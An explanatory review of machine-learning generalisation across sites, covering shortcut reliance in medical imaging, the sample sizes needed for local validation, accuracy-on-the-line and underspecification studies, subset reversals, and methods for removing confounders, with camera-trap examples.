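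The sepsis model is better evidence for testing at more sites than for abandoning external validation, because independent tests of the finished model exposed the problem. A developer who plans to sell a model to hundreds of hospitals also has to decide whether it is worth offering at all, and a test at one hospital can't settle that. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the intended use. A model for one hospital needs local and silent tests, and a model for several hospitals also needs tests across institutions.

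### Tasks too varied for any test set

Similar doubts have arisen in ecology. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that a test score predicts the error rate in use only if the new images vary in the same way as the test images. They think this almost never holds for open-ended tasks. An animal in front of an automatic camera can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and beside any other species, and a finite set of pictures can't cover all the combinations. They cite a camera-trap model whose accuracy fell steeply on other datasets from the same region, and research on bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. Users may not notice such failures because a model that works badly can still seem very confident, as Murray says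 in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray propose that researchers who report a score also publish the test images and the conditions under which they expect the score to hold, so that users can compare those images with their own. They also propose that journals more often require authors to link to a preview tool, a web page that runs the model on images the user has already labelled. Such tools are common on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but they note that the scientific literature seems to lack them.

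The preview tool is more promising than comparing images by eye, which would not have revealed the magnetic field strengths in the breast scans because people can't see them. With the tool, an ecologist who labels 100 photographs can estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within about 6 percentage points, without knowing which differences between images matter.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that because test sets are finite, most current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. Their argument does not fully support that conclusion, because an unfamiliar background does harm only if the model responds to it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The argument also applies to local tests, since an ecologist who tests a model on her own cameras in summer hasn't tested it on snow.

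### Cues that help at one site

A hospital that needs a model only for its own patients has less reason to object to shortcut reliance. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays come from portable units, and 30% of the patients X-rayed on them have the disease, compared with 5% of the others. These figures are the same as in the two-hospital example, and so is the result: a model that uses both the shadow on the lung and the type of unit has an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for one that uses only the shadow. The type of unit is still irrelevant to the construct, but here its association with the disease is real, and ignoring it would make the ranking of patients less accurate.

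Badgeley and colleagues object to such cues only when a model advises a doctor, who may count the same evidence twice. To measure the effect, they simulated a doctor who combines an image model's score with facts about the patient, such as age and recent falls, as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84 for hip fractures, compared with 0.79 from the facts alone and 0.86 from a model that learned from the image and the facts together. Counting some evidence twice therefore did little damage to the ranking. But the AUC measures only ranking, and a doctor who overestimates every risk may rank all her patients correctly and still treat too many of them.

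A portable X-ray also reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is very ill, so the predictions of a model that recognises one are partly based on what doctors already think. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could predict outcomes from such information. They trained models on 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using patients' demographic details, facts about the admission, and the charges for the first day. The charges show which tests and drugs the staff ordered but contain no test results. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full medical records at two hospitals.

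Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think models of this kind could help a hospital plan its staffing, where it doesn't matter whether a prediction is based on the patient's physiology or the doctor's suspicions. They are much more cautious about using them to guide decisions about individual patients. Suppose a doctor orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition, and the result is normal. She rules the condition out, but the model may still predict a high risk because she ordered the test.

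A cue can be accurate and stable at a site and still be unsafe to act on. Futoma and colleagues mention a 1990s model whose data showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because they received more intensive care. A model that had learned this pattern would pass a local test every year, as long as doctors kept giving asthmatics extra care. If the hospital used the model to decide who needed that care, asthmatics would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

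Relying on a local cue is therefore acceptable only under fairly narrow conditions. The cue must stay stable, nobody should add the same information to the score again, and acting on the score must not change what made the cue informative. Bed planning can meet all three conditions. A pneumonia detector meant to tell doctors something new fails the second if it relies on signs that the X-ray came from a portable unit, because the doctors already know whether they ordered a portable X-ray.

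### The cost of local testing

Many hospitals would struggle to find enough patients. To estimate a sensitivity S to within L on either side, with 95% confidence, when a share p of patients have the disease, the number of patients needed is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × p).

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* calls this sample-size formula Buderer's formula. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 138 before dividing by the prevalence, p, so the hospital needs about 140 patients with the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital must test about 7,000 people. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* sets a slightly stricter requirement of 158 people with the condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200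 cases in the rarer outcome group.

Under recurring validation, the hospital has to meet this requirement again at each check, and separately for every group of patients it wants results for. The requirement is much easier to meet for common conditions. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* describes a study at a clinic where about 20% of referred patients had cancer, and 365 participants were enough to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 percentage points.

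Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data are valuable, and cite a model that researchers adapted to Covid-19 patients using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But a hospital may need less data to adjust a model than to measure how well the adjusted model works. With 20 sick patients, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is about 13 percentage points.

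A hospital needs far fewer patients to detect that a model is failing badly than to estimate its performance precisely. If a model's true sensitivity is 90%, the chance that it finds ten or fewer of 20 sick patients is below one in 100,000. At 2% prevalence, a test of about 1,000 people would include about 20 sick patients, which is enough to reveal a model that misses half the cases, but not one whose sensitivity has slipped to 85%. Hospitals can also use confirmed cases from their archives instead of labelling thousands of new images. But the archives leave out patients whose disease nobody noticed, so the model's sensitivity may look better than it is.

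Some sites have too little data for even the small test. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that the underrepresentation of such regions may perpetuate global health inequity. To address the cost of local models, Shah suggests that hospitals share "recipes", the procedures for training and testing them. A site with a recipe needs less expertise, but it still needs enough patients. A small clinic could instead rely on results from a similar one, as Futoma and colleagues suggest for neighbouring hospitals with the same practices. Youssef and colleagues are sceptical, because there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment. They recommend a pilot phase even when sites seem similar. A pilot would reveal almost nothing at a clinic that sees three cases a year, so the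 best evidence available to it is from many other sites.

### Cues that change after the test

A model can also score well on an accurate local test while relying on a cue that is about to change. Suppose the hospital with the portable units buys more of them and starts to X-ray everyone at the bedside. The disease is as common as before, at 17.5% overall, but the model now scores every patient as if they were very ill. It gives patients with a shadow on the lung a risk of 63%, when the true figure is 46%.

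Recurring validation would reveal the error, but only after doctors had acted on the wrong risks for a while. At 2% prevalence, even a hospital with 20,000 suitable patients a year would wait about four months for each precise estimate of sensitivity. Some warning signs appear sooner. If doctors follow up every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, the share they follow up rises from 19% to about 31% after the purchase, which staff could notice before any diagnosis was confirmed. They would still have to work out whether the patients or the equipment had changed, which is much easier if they already know that the model responds to portable units.

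Later tests are also harder to interpret once doctors use the model. If it flags a patient and the doctors prevent the complication, the records show a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. *From bedside to bench* also says that validation after deployment has its own challenges, and it calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed.

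Futoma and colleagues want hospitals to look beyond a model's local scores, to understand how, when and why it works and to ask whether it is right for the right reasons. A hospital that knows its infection model depends on the antibiotic policy can revise the model as soon as the policy ends, without waiting for it to fail the next test.

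## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

A clinic that sees three cases of a disease a year can't test competing models on its own patients, so it has to choose between them by their published scores, most of which come from data much like the training data. This is sensible if the models that do best on familiar data also tend to do best elsewhere. Spurious features would then matter less than the examples so far suggest, because a model that got its high score by relying on the scanner or the image background should lose its lead at a new site.

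### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the models most accurate on familiar data are usually also the most accurate elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as logistic regression to modern neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, with one point per model, the points lay close to a straight line in most comparisons. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy elsewhere that the line accounts for.

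| Training source | Different source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
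| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The axes of these plots are not ordinary percentages. Miller and colleagues put each accuracy through the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which gives the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution has that share of its area to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A straight line in percentages would eventually run past 100%, but probit values have no upper limit. The line has the form

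Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset.

Even when the models fall exactly on a line, every one of them can be much less accurate elsewhere. Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −1. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data then gets 61% elsewhere, and one with 95% gets 74%. The second model is still better, but neither may be good enough to use. The clinic can use the line to choose between models, but nobody can work out the slope and offset without testing some models on data from the new source.

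Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Take a linear model that adds up weighted features and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. If the noise in the features is normally distributed,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = average score in favour of the right class / spread of the scores.

Suppose that at a new site the signal in every feature shrinks to α times its original size and the noise grows to γ times. This multiplies every model's probit value by α/γ, so plotting the new values against the original ones puts all the models on one line with slope α/γ. The class averages may also move in a random direction, but with thousands of features that direction is almost perpendicular to any given model's weights, so the move hardly affects the scores.

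The last step assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. This assumption fails when models rely on shortcuts, because the shift changes the scanner or background they learned to use. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. A hospital that buys new scanners can unintentionally have the same effect on a model that relies on the old ones.

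The exceptions Miller and colleagues found include Camelyon17, the only medical dataset they tested. It contains tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, from several hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% at a new one. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found linear trends in magnetic resonance imaging, so medicine is not always an exception. The relationship was also less regular for another split of the camera-trap images and for some artificial corruptions. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, which agrees with their theory.

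Miller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models by familiar accuracy only where the shift preserves the line. If a line appears for one shift, they consider it reasonable to expect one for similar shifts. That helps a developer who already has data from several sites, but it helps the clinic less, because the clinic doesn't know whether the shift caused by its own equipment resembles those in the camera-trap data or Camelyon17.

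### Models that differ only in their random seed

A linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere is easier to see when the models compared vary widely in accuracy. Models that score 95% on familiar data will probably do better almost anywhere than models that score 60%. But buyers more often have to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and the evidence that the higher-scoring one will also do better elsewhere is much weaker.

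*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models have nearly the same R_P(f), but they may have very different errors R_Q(f) on another population. The random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters, can affect which of these models a developer gets.

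Confounding and underspecification lead to different patterns of failure. If recognising the scanner improves accuracy on the training data, every model trained on those data should learn to do so, and all should fail in the same way at a new hospital. Under underspecification, the training data don't determine which features a model uses, so models from the same procedure can fail in different ways.

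D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. Average accuracy on the usual test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the usual images did not reliably predict accuracy on the pixelated ones. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because the networks' accuracy on the usual images varied no more than chance would produce, leaving no real differences from which to predict accuracy on the pixelated ones.

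In their retinopathy experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used a network intended for clinics that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs from the United States and India. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera type than on the ordinary images, and the smaller number of images could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types, but on the new type the same predicted risk corresponded to a different rate of disease in each version.

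A similar experiment with skin images gave weaker evidence. Ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin types at random to see how much variation small samples would produce. Only the variation for type IV, with 798 images, was clearly larger than that (p = 0.03). They tested four skin types, and four independent tests would give at least one p-value of 0.03 or less about 11% of the time by chance alone. They call the result exploratory. It also concerns subgroups of the ordinary test set, so it is only weak evidence about accuracy at new clinics.

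A language experiment by D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on shortcuts more directly. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and all had between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy on the main test. They then used a separate set of sentences in which one candidate was a person with a named profession, and the wording gave enough clues to find the answer without any assumptions about gender. For each version, they measured how strongly it associated each profession with women and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with nearly the same accuracy on the main test differed considerably in their use of gender stereotypes.

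These results suggest that a model can avoid a shortcut without losing accuracy on familiar data. But to tell which of ten retinal networks is most accurate on images from the fifth camera, a developer needs some of those images, or at least a test that imitates them.

### Subsets where the ranking reverses

A line fitted to models' accuracy on all the cases from a new site can also hide groups of patients for whom the models rank differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for groups where models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse.

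1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from that source.
2. Run every model on every case from the new source, and record whether it was right or wrong.
3. Choose a number of cases, S. Search for the S cases on which the correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their accuracy on those cases is as low as possible.
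4. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The third step has far too many possible subsets to check one by one, so Salaudeen and colleagues give each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjust the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to S. They use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final figure.

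The wildlife experiment used 2,980 models, trained on camera-trap photographs from three locations and tested on photographs from a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy at the familiar locations and their accuracy at the new one was 0.89 across all 6,122 new images, but −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 models, trained on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 new X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000.

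Those are ordinary (Pearson) correlations of the probit values, which a few extreme models can strongly affect. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it matters more to someone choosing between them. The next table uses the paper's more detailed results, which differ slightly from the figures above. For each dataset, it shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

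| Data from the new source | All cases | Correlation, all cases | Selected cases | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
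| Wildlife | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is convincing for online comments and for smaller subsets of the X-rays. On 30,000 selected X-rays, 42% of the total, both kinds of correlation were −0.99. The reversal is doubtful for hospital 5 and for the sketches, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data still tended to rank higher on the selected cases. For the 1,000 wildlife images, the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so the correlation of −0.77 seems to depend heavily on a minority of the models.

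The tissue samples come from the Camelyon17 collection, in which Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues used a different set of models and report overall correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for the same collection. The relationship therefore seems to depend on the models as well as the data. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that some real datasets stop showing strong positive correlations when researchers try a more diverse selection of models.

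### Whether a search always finds a bad subset

For any collection of models, a search through 71,433 X-rays might find a subset on which the better models do worse than the weaker ones, even if they are more accurate on every kind of X-ray. Some better models will still fail by chance on images that weaker models get right, and the search could collect those images.

If chance failures explained the effect, it should vanish for new models, which would fail on different images. It did not vanish in the X-ray data, where all the correlations in the table come from models that were not used in the search. Related networks might still fail by chance on the same images, so Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some families of network and the test on others. The reversal became weaker but remained.

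When the search selected 750 of the 3,929 sketches, the correlation on them was already 0.01, and it was clearly positive for larger subsets. The search can therefore fail to find a large subset with a weak or negative correlation. Random subsets of X-rays and other data generally kept the positive correlation of the whole. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since a large random sample should resemble the data it came from.

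Salaudeen and colleagues also tested whether they had simply collected difficult cases. They measured the correlation on the cases that most models got wrong and found that it was usually near zero. This control is weak for small subsets. The reported correlation is exactly 0.00 at many of these sizes, as one would expect if every model failed on every case, leaving no variation to correlate. For the 7,500 hardest X-rays it was −0.44, so difficulty may explain part of the effect. The comparison is much clearer for larger subsets. The correlation was 0.26 on the 30,000 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.99 on the 30,000 selected ones.

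Wrong labels are harder to dismiss as an explanation. If an X-ray shows disease but is labelled disease-free, a model that guesses will agree with the label half the time, while a good model will agree less often. A group of mislabelled X-rays would therefore produce a negative correlation, which would also appear in new models. The control with the hardest cases doesn't rule this out, because the guessing models agree with the wrong labels often enough that many mislabelled X-rays aren't counted among the hardest cases.

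One result counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, without training them on the familiar data. On the selected cases, the correlation for these models was positive in every dataset listed, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. Better vision-language models should also disagree with wrong labels, so the reversal is probably related to what the other models learned from the familiar data. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models may already have been trained on these public datasets, so the evidence isn't decisive.

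A more basic problem is that the size of a subset can exaggerate the harm. Suppose a weaker and a better model are both right on 50,000 easy X-rays out of the 71,433. The better model gets 1,000 fewer right among another 5,000 and 3,000 more right among the remaining 16,433. It is better overall by 2.8 percentage points but worse by 1.8 points on the 55,000 X-rays in the first two groups, even though at most 5,000 patients are affected. If other models lie between these two, the correlation on the 55,000 can be close to −1. The easy X-rays don't affect the ranking, so a search for a large subset can include any number of them.

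In Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation does not establish this, because the best model may be only slightly below average on the subset and worse on only a few of the cases in it. The results therefore don't show that better models are worse for three quarters of patients.

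The final step also tests the new models on the same cases that the search selected, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would reverse for other patients of the same kind. To test that, researchers would first have to describe what those patients have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues could partly do this for the X-rays, because they had information about the patients. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race, and in how many showed support devices or certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The share with no abnormality was almost the same, at 39% compared with 38% overall, so the search had not just separated healthy patients from sick ones. They also report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with those lung-lining conditions or an enlarged central chest area. For most of the other datasets, they had no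 such information, and descriptions generated by AI models were inconsistent.

The differences in support devices suggest a shortcut like the one with chest tubes, but don't prove there is one. To show that a device caused the errors, researchers would have to change only the device in the image, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink on moles. Salaudeen and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that accuracy on the line can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of cases. The results for X-rays and online comments support that claim, but not the stronger claim that spurious features explain most of the reversals.

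### Benchmarks that don't punish shortcuts

Many researchers use datasets with accuracy on the line to test whether new training methods make models more robust to spurious features. Standard training often does best in these tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that this result reflects the datasets more than the methods. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also audit leading datasets and find that most show accuracy on the line, which makes them unsuitable for these tests. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the association between the spurious feature and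 the label must reverse at the new site or become weak enough relative to the noise.

The formula for a linear model's accuracy shows why. Suppose a model sees two features, the bird and the background, which are equally informative in the training data. For each, the class averages are 1 and −1, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of w. If the background's association with the label at a new site is k times as strong as before, then

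Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (1 + kw) / √(1 + w²).

| Weight on the background | Familiar data (k = 1) | Slightly weaker (k = 0.8) | No association (k = 0) | Reversed (k = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The ranking stays the same when the association weakens only slightly, so the model that relies most on the background is still the most accurate, but the ranking disappears or reverses if the association does. Accuracy on the line at one new site is therefore no evidence that models ignore the background, since the backgrounds there may just be similar enough for the shortcut to keep working.

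A cue can predict the label at every hospital and still be the wrong thing for a model to detect, as with the chest tubes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the opposite view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds in aggregate at a new site. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy could reasonably agree.

To test whether a method removes shortcut reliance, researchers need data where shortcuts fail, so they should avoid datasets that show accuracy on the line. But they should include those datasets when estimating how often shortcuts fail in practice. If every dataset on which the best models keep their lead counted as a misspecified benchmark, no result could show that spurious features were a minor problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change real associations.

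*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that even without reversed associations, noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere negative. Medical datasets often have noisy labels, like those that software extracted from radiologists' reports for the pneumonia network. So even if the clinic knows of no scanner or marker whose association with disease has reversed, it can't assume that accuracy on its patients will follow the line.

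## Whether better training, more data or larger models remove the problem

A clinic that can't predict how well a model will work on its own patients would be better off with a model that doesn't rely on shortcuts. Researchers have tried to build such models by changing the training procedure, collecting more varied data, and starting from large networks already trained on huge image collections.

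### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but someone has to identify the spurious feature first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that only requires developers to divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, in which spurious associations differ in strength. The method assumes that a real sign of disease has the same relationship to the disease in every hospital, whereas a spurious feature predicts it well in one hospital and poorly in another.

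The method splits the model into two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an image into features, and the second, w, turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the goal is to

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ),

on condition that, in every environment e, no other w would give a lower error with the same Φ.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea by training models to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit printed in red or green. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit's shape would still be right only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other. Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, more often than shape does, so standard training learns to use colour.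 But a red digit has a 90% chance of belonging to one class in the first environment and an 80% chance in the second, so no single w gives the best probabilities in both. Shape is 75% accurate in both, so it satisfies the condition. In the test images, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Standard training scored 17% on these images, and invariant risk minimisation scored 67%.

Checking the condition exactly is too hard for a neural network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

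minimise: the sum over e of [R_e + λ × ‖∇R_e‖²].

Here ∇R_e is the gradient, with respect to w, of the error in environment e. It measures how much a small change in w would alter that error, and it is zero when no small change would reduce it. The developers choose the constant λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The two-hospital example, with A and B as the environments, shows how the method can fail. A patient with a shadow on the lung has a 63% risk of disease at A and 17% at B, because the disease is more common at A, so the shadow alone doesn't satisfy the condition. The shadow and the scanner together do, since a single w can assign 63% to a shadow on A's scanner and 17% to one on B's. The method would therefore keep the scanner. If the disease were equally common at both hospitals, the shadow alone would be enough, but then the scanner wouldn't help standard training either.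 The method is more useful for a cue like the colour of the digits, which varies within each environment.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared invariant risk minimisation and other methods for unfamiliar data. The paper introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, including one of camera-trap photographs, that each contain several sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method on all the sources but one, tested it on the remaining one, and gave every method the same tuning effort. No method reliably beat carefully tuned standard training. They also pointed out that a method with a setting such as λ is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose that setting, because in real use nobody has labelled data from the new site to choose it with.

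This result is weaker evidence against these methods if models that rely on shortcuts can still score well on the test, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue is true of many such benchmarks. Still, a developer who adopts one of these methods for a new hospital has little evidence that it will help.

### Removing a known confounder

Medical researchers often do know which feature worries them, and they can use that knowledge in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares several ways of doing so. Most of them make the network describe each image with four numbers, two for the disease (z₁) and two for the confounder (z₂). The network has to predict the disease from z₁ and the confounder from z₂, and it pays a penalty if the two pairs are related:

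total loss = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂).

D measures statistical dependence. It can be distance correlation, which is high when images that lie far apart in z₁ also tend to lie far apart in z₂. It can also be mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about z₂ from z₁ and has to be estimated by a second network during training. A third option, maximum mean discrepancy, gave the weakest results. Adversarial training instead uses a second classifier that is trained to predict the confounder from the features, while the network learns features that prevent accurate prediction. Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, requires no change to the network. It repeats images with rare combinations of disease and confounder until the two are no longer correlated.

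The benchmark has three tasks. The first is to sort handwritten digits, with thick or thin strokes as the confounder. The second is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The third is to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with a filter the researchers added to imitate scanner noise as the confounder. The confounder matched the label in 95% of the training images but in only 5% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives the AUC on that reversed test.

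| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, the model with standard training ranked patients slightly worse than chance, and rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement. The mutual-information method did as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing.

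The experiment also shows that a network can encode a spurious feature without relying on it much. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the standard network's disease features with 85% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 67% after rebalancing and to 52%, close to guessing, with the mutual-information penalty. Yet the rebalanced and penalized networks had nearly the same AUC on the reversed X-rays, so the information about sex that remained after rebalancing did little harm to predictions. On the eye scans, a classifier could still identify the filter with 80% accuracy after rebalancing. The rebalanced network had a lower AUC there than networks trained with methods that removed this information, but its AUC also varied a good deal between training runs.

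All these methods need a label for the confounder on every training image. Rebalancing also needs images that break the link between the confounder and the diagnosis, to repeat during training. The breast-scan dataset had none, because every tumour slice came from a weaker magnet. The benchmark's test images came from the same collections as its training images, with only the mix changed, so it doesn't measure performance at a new hospital. It also considers only one confounder at a time, and the paper warns that a network may turn to another cue once the first is gone, as the knee X-ray networks did.

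In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on data with several confounders. In one experiment, the networks had to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. During training, sex and the study that supplied the scan each matched the age group about 90% of the time. When both associations were reversed, a network with standard training was right 27% of the time. Networks trained to ignore only one of the two confounders averaged 46%, still below chance. Fay and colleagues' own method, which separates age from both confounders, reached 82.8%.

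Rebalancing reached 81.9% on the same test. On scans where the confounders were unrelated to age, it reached 87.3%, compared with 82.6% for the new method. In two further experiments with chest X-rays, the two approaches were within a point of each other on the reversed tests. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, and therefore the computation needed for training. This is a fair reason to prefer their method for large datasets, but both approaches require the developer to name the confounders in advance.

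### Camera traps at new locations

Nobody can list every confounder in a forest. The alternative is to train on images from so many places that no background is associated with any one species. Camera traps are a good test of this approach because each camera stays in one spot. The background hardly changes over thousands of pictures, then changes completely at the next site.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras, all in the American Southwest so that the same species would appear throughout. They trained a network on pictures taken on even days by ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken on odd days by the same ten and on pictures from nine others.

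| Pictures | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar at the known and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The background explains part of the gap, since cropping the pictures to the animal cut it from 22 percentage points to 11. But even with cropped pictures, the network made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at known ones. A crop keeps some of the scenery around the animal's outline, and it doesn't change the lighting, the camera or the angle. Beery and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training meant to hide the location from the classifier, but it brought no improvement.

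Ten locations is a small sample. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) assembled almost 3 million pictures from 18 studies in ten American states, explicitly to vary the backgrounds behind each species. They limited each species to 100,000 pictures per location because cattle made up half of the original collection. They trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species, and tested it on a random tenth of the pictures and on four datasets from elsewhere.

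| Test pictures | Number | Accuracy | Right species among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the collection | about 300,000 | 96.8% | not reported overall |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

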